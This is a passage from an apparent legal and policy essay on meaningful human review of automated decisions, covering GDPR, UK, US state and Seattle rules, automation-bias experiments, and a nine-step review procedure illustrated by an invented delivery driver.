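If a human is meaningfully involved, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply, however much the software influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that for public bodies an older rule fills part of the gap. Under this rule, a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock stated it in a 1976 House of Lords case between the education secretary and the council of Tameside, near Manchester. The newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the secretary ordered it to go ahead with the previous plan to abolish them. He thought there was too little time left to select pupils, particularly as teachers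 were threatening not to cooperate. He lost, partly because he had never found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

Huq argues that an official who relies on software has to inquire about the software as well as the case. Suppose a council officer refuses housing support because a system rated the application as probably fraudulent. The officer may have read the whole file, but if nobody at the council knows whether the system has been right in the past, or whether its makers tested it on people like this applicant, the council may lack information it needs to decide rationally. The more the officer relies on the rating, the more the council needs to know about it. None of the data protection rules is as direct on this point.

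The duty is limited because courts let the public body decide how far to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, whose textbook on administrative law Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be adapted to AI, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once an official relies on it. This is a scholar's argument, based on cases that do not involve AI. It also does not help someone whom a private company has turned down.

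A related principle of public law forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, which means giving up in advance their freedom to choose. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an official who could choose among several outcomes but sets up a process that only allows accepting or rejecting an algorithm's recommendation. The official reviews each case and has full authority to reject the recommendation, but can't choose any of the other outcomes within that process.

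### California, Colorado and Seattle

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the rules come from states and cities. California's privacy regulations apply from January 2027 to employers that use automated technology for important decisions. The regulations recognise human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If all three conditions hold, the technology does not "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, and the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

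California will also bar employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, starting in July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947, in September 2026, after vetoing an earlier bill with the same ban, SB 7, in 2025. Under SB 7, an employer who relied mainly on software would have needed a reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. That is close to the corroboration that UPS promised its drivers.

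Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), the act drops the compulsory risk programmes and impact assessments of the state's 2024 AI law and focuses on telling people about adverse decisions. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, which includes any case where the software's output was more than a trivial factor. The trade group CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is much lower than California's and asked Colorado to tighten it.

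An employer in Colorado therefore can't escape the law by having a manager make the final decision. But the employer could still say that the manager ignored the tool's score. In August, the state published its first draft of the detailed rules and asked the public to choose between two tests for when a tool counts, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains. The November version presumes that a score the employer saw shaped the decision. This seems fair, because the applicant can't show what the manager was thinking, and an employer who wants its managers to decide without the score can hide it from them.

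The August draft also described the review that a person can demand after an adverse decision. According to a summary by the law firm Seyfarth, the reviewer must, where feasible, not be a subordinate of the person who made the first decision or otherwise depend on them, have suitable training and the power to change the outcome, and be able to do the review without the software. The person affected can see the scores and inferences about them in a form that helps them decide whether to ask for a correction or a review. These are good conditions, and the ban on subordinates reduces a pressure that most other rules don't address. But the Act requires a review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". Although the draft presumes in favour of review for some decisions, how much the right protects people will depend largely on how regulators apply that phrase.

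Seattle's ordinance on "deactivation", the apps' word for closing a worker's account, comes closest to writing just cause into law. It took effect in January 2025 and covers companies such as food and grocery delivery services. Before deactivating a worker, a company must have given fair notice of a written policy that is reasonably related to running the business safely and efficiently. It must also investigate fairly and objectively, show that the violation probably happened, apply the policy consistently, and choose a penalty that fits the offence and takes account of the worker's history. In most cases it must give 14 days' notice, but it can act at once over egregious misconduct.

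Those conditions are Daugherty's seven questions, with the two on investigation combined into one. The city does not need to determine whether a decision was "solely" automated, because the company must conduct the same investigation whether a manager or an algorithm first flagged the worker.

### Who has to prove it

Only the organisation knows what its reviewers did, so a rule that made the affected person prove that the review was a rubber stamp would rarely help anyone. The GDPR instead requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Uber lost the Kraków argument largely because it described a review without showing what the reviewers had done. Under the ICO's draft, organisations should record how the human took part in each decision. Colorado's presumption similarly spares the applicant, at an earlier stage, from having to prove that the score mattered at all.

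Under the *Tameside* duty, the burden of proof is on the person who challenges the decision. A woman who loses her housing support would have to persuade a court that no reasonable council could have thought it knew enough about its software, even though the council holds most of the evidence.

Rules for human review can also specify how sure the reviewer must be before letting a decision stand. In the Minnesota awards, employers won less often when the arbitrator named a strict standard. Seattle's standard is a preponderance of the evidence. The GDPR, the AI Act and the UK's Article 22A set no standard of proof, so a reviewer could follow the ICO's draft guidance and still close an account on suspicion alone.

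### The seven tests in the statutes

In the table, "partly" means that a rule addresses one of Daugherty's questions but requires less than he wanted, and a dash means that the rule doesn't address the question.

| Rule | Warning | Sensible rule | Inquiry before decision | Fair inquiry | Substantial evidence | Even-handedness | Fitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and guideline | – | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
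| AI Act Article 14 | – | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Platform Work Directive | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| UK Article 22A and draft guidance | – | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| California privacy regulations | – | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| California SB 947 | – | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Colorado Act and rules | – | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Seattle ordinance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

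Most entries under "inquiry before decision" mean only that a person must look at the case first, with no duty to hear the worker. The directive is marked "partly" for warnings because platforms must tell workers the grounds for closing accounts. Colorado gets no credit for prior inquiry because its review comes after the decision.

The dashes are there partly because different laws cover different questions. Data protection law governs how an organisation uses information, while employment law covers whether it had a good reason to dismiss someone. For example, a British employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal, and the tribunal will ask whether the employer investigated reasonably. But many people who work through apps are not employees and cannot bring that claim, and rejected job applicants and borrowers have no comparable one.

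### When the duty protects the system

Requiring human oversight can also make a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms whose work the Dutch regulator cites, made this objection in 2022 after examining 41 policies with such a requirement. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that promising it lets governments adopt flawed tools they would otherwise have had to justify. The EDPS similarly warned that adding a human should not serve to "deflect accountability" for what a system decides.

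British law makes this objection stronger. Under Article 22C, a recruiter who leaves rejections to software must tell candidates about it, let them respond and allow them to contest the result. The recruiter owes them none of these safeguards if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A candidate gains more than she loses if the review is good, but if it only appears good, she loses her right to challenge the result unless she can persuade the ICO or a court to examine what the reviewer actually did. Recruiters therefore have an incentive to make reviews look meaningful, and California's privacy regulations create the same incentive.

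Even a review that passes every legal test can serve a bad purpose. The Dutch regulator's consultation draft describes an insurance intermediary that tells both the designers of its algorithm and the human reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Its reviewers might have time, training and formal authority and still refuse claims the insurer ought to pay. The regulator cautions that a long list of questions about process can hide that a decision is itself unethical.

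Dropping the duty would not solve this. Without Article 22, the French drivers' complaint about the suspensions would have had a much weaker legal basis, and Uber might not have had to say who reviewed anything. A better answer is to stop rewarding companies merely for having a human present. Under Colorado's law, adding a manager's signature does not take away a rejected applicant's right to ask for a review, at least where regulators consider a review commercially reasonable.

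## Why reviewers go along with the machine, and what reduces it

The EU's AI Act, Britain's draft guidance and California's privacy regulations are all based on the assumption that a trained reviewer with enough authority and information will notice when software is wrong. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, mostly by having people work with a machine programmed to make mistakes. In most of these experiments, people followed much of the wrong advice, even when they could see evidence against it. A few groups of reviewers did better, and their working conditions suggest what an organisation could change.

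### Reliable gauges and an unreliable computer

In the late 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

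The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, Skitka reported in *Automation*, a paper for NASA on the experiment that she and two colleagues published in 1999. Students who had only the gauges and map missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid followed 3.92 of those instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

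The students knew the aid made mistakes. On average they guessed that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. So people can know that a system makes mistakes and still not check it. Because the aid was usually right, students who had it still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would have judged the aid a success.

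According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), virtually all the professional pilots in a simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that a real fire would show up on five other indicators, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In a related study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A reviewer's honest account of what she checked may therefore be wrong.

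### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green compared research of this kind with what governments were asking of reviewers. The strictest of the 41 policies he examined called for "meaningful" oversight, which generally meant that reviewers should have the power to override the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should consider all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

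Green argued that the evidence was against all three. Reviewers with the power to override often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of how an algorithm works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People also find it hard to weigh an algorithm's advice against other factors, because they start to pay more attention to the ones it emphasises. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

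He concluded that officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. Before adopting one, a public agency should have to publish evidence that its reviewers can catch the mistakes, and then get public approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, earlier than most laws on automated decisions do.

Green's argument is weakest where he generalises across very different jobs. A judge predicting whether a defendant will reoffend cannot look up the answer, while a benefits officer checking an income figure can. He acknowledged one group of public employees, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had overridden many of an algorithm's errors.

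### Rare errors and first impressions

People miss a larger share of the targets they are looking for when those targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured this among people who label data for AI systems. As targets became more common, labelers missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. In one version of the experiment, where 10% of cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets.

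Errors in a decent automated system are much rarer than that. In the example of 1,000 decisions with 20 mistakes, the reviewer is looking for something that appears in 2% of cases. More accurate software harms fewer people, but probably makes each remaining mistake harder to catch. Attention can also lapse quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small experiment on supervising AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between.

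Anchoring is a separate problem. Once people have seen an answer, their judgment tends to move towards it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

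| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, so the percentages don't apply to clinical practice.

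The mammogram study also can't separate the effect of seeing a number from the effect of respect for computers. *Do as AI say*, an experiment with physicians, helps separate the two because it labelled some advice as coming from an AI and some as coming from a human. The physicians often failed to reject wrong advice whichever label it had. If that holds elsewhere, a foreman's written recommendation would influence a plant manager in much the same way as a score on a screen.

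### What the call workers could see

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home or the family is to be reported again. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

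After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had given the model wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a record, so some of the scores workers saw had been too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared those scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

The workers investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The results of the visits supported these choices, as more than half of the underrated families visited were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other families visited in that range.

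This is strong evidence because trained staff were making real decisions and nobody had planted the fault. But the workers still investigated most of the families that the software had wrongly labelled, and except at the top of the scale, they showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high. The evidence also covers only miscalculated scores, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child.

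De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because they had their own evidence. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the family's true history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so later recruits might do worse. The researchers couldn't test either explanation, because every worker had the same access.

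Skitka's students also had independent evidence, and it was better than the call workers' because the students' gauges were never wrong. The difference may be that call workers listen to the call as part of their job, whereas the students had to look away from the target to check a gauge. If so, giving reviewers access to a file helps less than arranging the work so that they can't decide without opening it.

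### Reviewers who resist

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany chose which of these "applicants" to hire or lend to. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if an applicant they had chosen turned out to be productive or to repay well.

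About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected its grade.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI they tended to favour women, but with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination, even though the experimenters had warned them about it.

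However, the professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But a recommendation that changes only a few choices can still turn a preference for women into a preference for men, even though no individual reviewer would look like a rubber stamp.

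People may also be selective about which recommendations they follow. Gaudeul's team cites earlier research in which people relied on algorithms more when the advice matched their existing beliefs. In one of those experiments, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform badly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the experiment found no general automation bias, but the selective reliance would still have disadvantaged those teachers.

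Too much resistance is also a problem. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, none of the five cardiologists consistently accepted an AI's advice about a narrowed heart valve. Those who accepted more of it generally improved more, and two improved significantly, but the gain for the whole group was too small to rule out chance.

### Time, effort and blame

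De-Arteaga's team also cites earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on decision aids. At the 1.2 seconds per case that ProPublica reported for Cigna, the reviewer's psychology hardly matters, because nobody can read a medical record that fast.

Even a little extra work can also discourage reviewers from correcting a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Many organisations create this kind of obstacle by requiring written reasons or a supervisor's approval to disagree with the AI but only a click to agree. In Allegheny County, workers investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before the software was introduced and 71% afterwards. The county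 introduced the score and the approval rule together, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the rule.

Fear of blame is harder to study in a laboratory. Reviewers can blame the system if they accept a wrong recommendation, but not if they override a correct one. None of the experiments here threatened anyone with discipline, so the best evidence comes from real workplaces, such as Debby Day's account of the pressure on her at Cigna. Thirteen of the professionals in the Commission's experiment said in interviews that they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines.

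### Judging first

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has reached one. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in November, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They call their 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI.

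Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. In the trial it gave the right answer for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The others heard the sound and recorded their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong on all ten sounds in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they contradicted it. They therefore followed it on 42% of those sounds, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

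Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied so much between individuals that this gap could be due to chance, and the two groups did about equally well over the whole trial. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that judging first is enough, but only weak reason to think it does harm.

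The answers participants gave before they saw the AI's answer help explain why. The accuracy of these first answers stayed roughly stable throughout the trial, and in the last three blocks it was higher than that of the final, AI-assisted answers. It seems that participants often heard the sound correctly but gave way when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question themselves. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

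Real systems seldom go from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately showed a picture that didn't match the sound, which may itself have confused people. Doctors normally know more about a patient than age group, sex and one recording.

The participants could also abandon their first answers without giving a reason. An organisation could record the first answer and refer every case where it differs from the AI's to someone else. The trial didn't test that procedure, but its results suggest it would have some value, because the unaided answers contained information that was missing from the final ones. A hospital that compared its doctors' first answers with the AI's would have seen more disagreements as the AI got worse, even if every doctor then accepted the AI's answer.

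### Explanations

Explaining the software's reasoning has a poor record of getting reviewers to question it, both in the studies Green reviewed and in other experiments. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment its writers ran in which people used an algorithm that gave bad recommendations. The participants did not learn to disregard the recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals could see that the generic AI was giving applicants credit for being male, but it still influenced them.

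That explanation showed the professionals which characteristics mattered but gave them no fact to check. If a screen instead listed the records behind a score, the reviewer could compare them with the file. De-Arteaga's team thought that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault in Allegheny County's tool, but that a neat summary might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records and so made the workers easier to mislead. The tool showed no inputs, so the county's experience doesn't settle whether showing them helps.

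### Training

A second simulator experiment in Skitka's report to NASA tested several remedies at once with 144 students. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias, the two kinds of mistake it causes, and how to avoid them.

The students who learned about the bias followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those who learned only that they could check. Neither ordering students to verify nor displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction produced a reliable improvement. None of the training affected how many events students missed when the aid failed to announce them. So training may help a reviewer question a refusal the software recommends, but is less likely to help her notice an applicant the software should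 have flagged and didn't.

General training about AI is not enough to stop people from going along with its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their average score for diagnostic reasoning was 73%, compared with 85% for the other half, whose suggestions had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

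In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, asking physicians to think about how far they trusted the AI also did not make their diagnoses more accurate. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the exercise gave them no feedback on this error. Professionals in the Commission's interviews complained of a similar lack of feedback. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, along with guidelines on when to override the system. One way to produce such data is to place seeded errors, which are cases where the AI's output is known to be wrong, among the real cases.

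### Accountability

Studies conflict on whether making reviewers answer for their decisions reduces automation bias. De-Arteaga's team cites a study in which accountability to other people reduced it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in airline-type cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

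Mosier and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Professional pilots may also feel so responsible for a flight already that an experimenter can add little to that feeling. What people are accountable for probably matters too. Cigna's monthly scorecards made the medical directors accountable for how fast they cleared claims, which would tend to make them agree with the software more.

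### A second reader

In the experiment with 144 students, some worked alone and others in pairs, with the second student acting as co-pilot. Both students in a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. The pairs made as many mistakes of each kind as the students working alone. People often put in less effort when they share a task, and the co-pilot was also solving multiplication problems. More fundamentally, both students saw the same wrong instruction on the same screen.

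Combining the answers of people who worked separately is more promising. In the data-labelling experiment, it usually reduced both missed targets and false alarms. It did not reduce missed targets in the version where 10% of cases were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. A majority vote doesn't help when each reviewer is more likely than not to miss a target. If each of three reviewers independently has a 55% chance of missing an error, the chance that at least two of them miss it is about 57%.

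If one objection is enough to stop a decision, however, two independent reviewers who each miss 55% of errors would together let through only about 30%. They would also raise more false alarms, since either could hold up a correct decision. The calculation assumes that the reviewers don't influence each other. If both see the same score, or the second sees the first one's signature, they will tend to miss the same errors. A second reviewer is therefore likely to be most useful if she starts from the evidence, without knowing what the software or her colleague decided. None of these experiments tested exactly that arrangement.

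### Lighter caseloads

None of these studies compared reviewers with heavy and light caseloads either, so the evidence for giving them more time is mostly indirect. Enough time doesn't guarantee a good review. The participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

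But most of the other remedies only work if reviewers have enough time. A reviewer can't form an independent view, open the original records or question the affected person in a few seconds. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials they issued in two months, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for those two months. A company unwilling to pay for that could have its software refuse fewer claims and pay the small ones without review, as Cigna used to do with many small claims.

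## Carrying out a review, step by step

Extra time helps only if the reviewer knows how to use it. Daugherty wrote his seven questions for arbitrators looking back at a dismissal, but most of them also work as instructions for someone checking a decision before it takes effect. The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024) sets out a similar legal procedure for people who work through apps. A company considering closing a worker's account must usually give a warning, explain the reason, have a human consider the reply, make any further inquiries the reply calls for, and put its decision in writing. The code took effect in February 2025, and the government amended it in June 2026. Workers can complain to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. Its decisions sometimes quote at length from the companies' files, which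 are good evidence of how real reviews go wrong.

### An invented driver

Marta, Neil and Asha are invented, and so is their case. Marta delivers meals for an app. Within two weeks, three of her customers reported that their orders had never arrived, and the app refunded them. Fraud-detection software gave her account a score of 0.91 out of 1 and recommended closing it, as it does whenever a score passes 0.90.

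In the bad review, the case went to Neil on the fraud team. His screen showed the score, the words "Likely theft of orders" and two buttons. He clicked "Close account", picked "Fraud confirmed" from a menu and moved on after 57 seconds. Marta got an email about "fraudulent activity".

In the good review, the case went to Asha, who spent 50 minutes on it over three days. Most of what she did differently depended on choices the company had made before the software flagged anybody.

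### Choices to make before any case arrives

Neil was the wrong reviewer because his team ran the software and managers judged the team by how much fraud it stopped. Asha worked in a separate office, reported to somebody with no stake in the software, and could keep an account open without asking permission. She could question the fraud team about the score, but they had no say in her decision. But she knew less than Neil about how drivers steal, so the company had to train her.

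At the ride-hailing company Lyft, an appeal goes to another member of the safety team, who looks at the evidence already presented, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. The second reviewer may catch a mistake, but has the same employer, team and file as the first. IAPP's *Automated decision-making or automated decision execution* lists reporting lines, staff training and the timing of the human's involvement among the usual criteria for judging whether a decision is solely automated.

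A detached reviewer can still have too little freedom. In July 2025, Uber Eats closed the account of Umair Ayyub, a courier in Canberra, because his satisfaction rating had fallen below 85%. According to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*, staff in the Philippines or India reviewed his reply but could consider only five listed matters, which did not include parking, traffic or the difficulty of delivering to blocks of flats. In April 2026, an appeal panel of the Commission ordered Uber Eats to take him back, holding that the code requires a judgment "which would need to be made by a human actor". The panel called the company's approach "illogical and arbitrary", as Ittimani (2026) reported in *Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers*.

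One person should also be responsible for the case from start to finish. *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (Sloan, 2026), a decision by a member of the Commission, describes how Uber Eats restored a courier's access with a warning just after midnight, then told him that afternoon it might close his account. Separate teams had made the two decisions. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, guidance for London councils, calls for a human who can control an automated process, explain what happened and answer residents directly, which is hard to do when nobody has seen the whole case.

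The company must also choose between fresh and deferential review. When software made the first decision, the review should be fresh, because nobody has weighed the evidence yet. If Marta later appealed against Asha's decision, a colleague could reasonably defer to Asha's choice of penalty, provided the file showed a proper inquiry. Australian law makes a similar distinction. A company that follows the code needs only reasonable grounds for believing the worker did what they are accused of. If it breaks the code, it must prove the accusation to the Commission, which decides the question for itself.

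The last choice is whether to suspend people during a review. Marta's alleged thefts amounted to the price of a few meals, so the company let her keep working and had her customers give a four-digit code at the door. A report of drunk driving would justify suspending the driver before investigating. Suspension should be paid and have an end date. Justice Marshall noted in *Loudermill* that having to pay a suspended worker gives the company a reason to finish quickly. For workers without a fixed wage, the company could use the Australian tribunal's method of calculating lost pay, which takes average weekly earnings before the suspension and subtracts any replacement earnings and the fuel and other costs the driver avoided.

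Ride-hailing drivers have reason to fear that a deactivation will be permanent. Chicago city data in POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026) show that only about 3.5% of the more than 30,000 drivers deactivated since 2019 had been reinstated by July 2026. The data don't show how many of them should have been reinstated.

### Nine steps

| Step | Asha's minutes | When a reviewer can skip it |
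|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the driver knew the rule | 2 | The offence is obviously wrong, such as theft |
| 2. Check that the system measures something relevant to the rule | 3 | Someone has checked this type of flag before, and the software hasn't changed |
| 3. State the charge so that she can answer it | 5 | The reviewer can already clear her |
| 4. Obtain evidence the system did not produce | 15 | She admits the charge, and nothing contradicts her |
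| 5. Hear her | 10 | The reviewer can already clear her, or she ignores repeated attempts to reach her |
| 6. Decide which facts the evidence proves | 5 | Never |
| 7. Compare like cases | 4 | The evidence proves no offence |
| 8. Choose a proportionate consequence | 2 | The evidence proves no offence |
| 9. Record the reasons | 4 | Never, though two sentences may do |

### The rule and the measurement

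Everyone knows they can lose their job for stealing a customer's dinner, so Asha didn't need proof that Marta had read a rule against it. She did need proof that Marta had read the rule against pressing "Delivered" before reaching the door, a lesser offence that the data suggested. Marta had accepted the app's rules, including this one, in January.

This step fails when people learn of a rule only after the conduct it is used to judge. Uber Eats introduced its 85% minimum in late 2024, told Ayyub about it in February 2025, and then judged him partly on earlier ratings. It never told drivers how it calculated the result. Against the other courier, Zeeshan Khan, the company relied on a document explaining why people lose their accounts. Sloan gave it no weight because nothing showed that Khan had ever seen it. A reviewer can spot this failure in a file when the date of notice is missing or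 later than the alleged offence. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a report on Seattle's arbitration scheme for ride-hailing drivers, refers to mounting evidence that companies don't follow their own policies on fair warning.

Asha then asked the fraud team what had raised the score. Three inputs had raised it: the refunds, the distance between Marta's phone and the customer's address when she pressed "Delivered", and a login from a new phone. The refunds had some bearing on theft. The distance was better evidence that Marta had pressed the button early than that she had stolen anything. The new phone might have meant that somebody else was using the account, or just that Marta had bought a phone. Gregory Hardin, a driver interviewed in the article with the Chicago figures, said Uber flagged his account for a login on another device and deactivated it two weeks after he bought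 an iPhone.

Accurate data can be irrelevant too. The *2021 Annual Narrative Report* of Seattle's Drivers Union gives the example of a driver who was deactivated because of an accident that was on their record but was not their fault. Ratings can be sparse and hard to interpret. In Ayyub's case, customers and merchants rated only 7.2% of deliveries, and nine of his 20 recent bad ratings had no explanation, so nobody could tell whether they were about him or something else, such as parking.

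If a file contains a score but not its inputs, the reviewer probably never made this check. The check takes little work because the company can do most of it once for each type of flag. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the case fits the type.

### A charge she can answer

"Fraudulent activity" gave Marta nothing to respond to. Asha wrote instead that customers had reported missing orders at Harbour Court on 3 and 9 March and at Mill Lane on 12 March, that Marta had marked all three as delivered, and that the company was considering closing her account because she might have kept the orders. Asha included the times and addresses but not the customers' names, and explained how Marta could reply and by when.

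Philippa Collins pointed out on the UK Labour Law Blog in 2021 that British unfair dismissal law requires an employer to show one principal reason for a dismissal. This is awkward for an employer whose software has combined dozens of data points. The requirement is also useful to a reviewer, who doesn't yet have an allegation against a worker if they can't explain the score in one sentence about what the worker did.

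Khan's case shows what happens when a worker isn't told the details of a complaint against him. A woman complained that at one in the morning he had asked whether she was alone and wanted her Snapchat details. Uber Eats told him only that he might have asked "personal questions" on 16 July. By his account, he made 15 to 20 deliveries that night. He asked which delivery it was and whether the customer was female, but the caller refused to say. He guessed, and described a man who had seemed drunk. Anyone who compared his answer with the complaint could have seen that he was talking about a different delivery, but nobody told him.

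Uber Eats feared that drivers might retaliate against customers whose homes they had visited. The code lets a company withhold information that could endanger someone, but Sloan held that this exception covers safety, not privacy in general. A reviewer can often describe the incident without naming the person. If even that is too risky, the company has to accept that the driver's failure to explain the incident proves very little.

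The clearest sign of a bad notice is a reply that doesn't match the charge. Another sign is that the wording of the charge keeps changing. The charge against Khan began as "inappropriate behaviour", became personal questions, and ended as "multiple instances of sexual misconduct", which Sloan found incorrect even on the company's own evidence.

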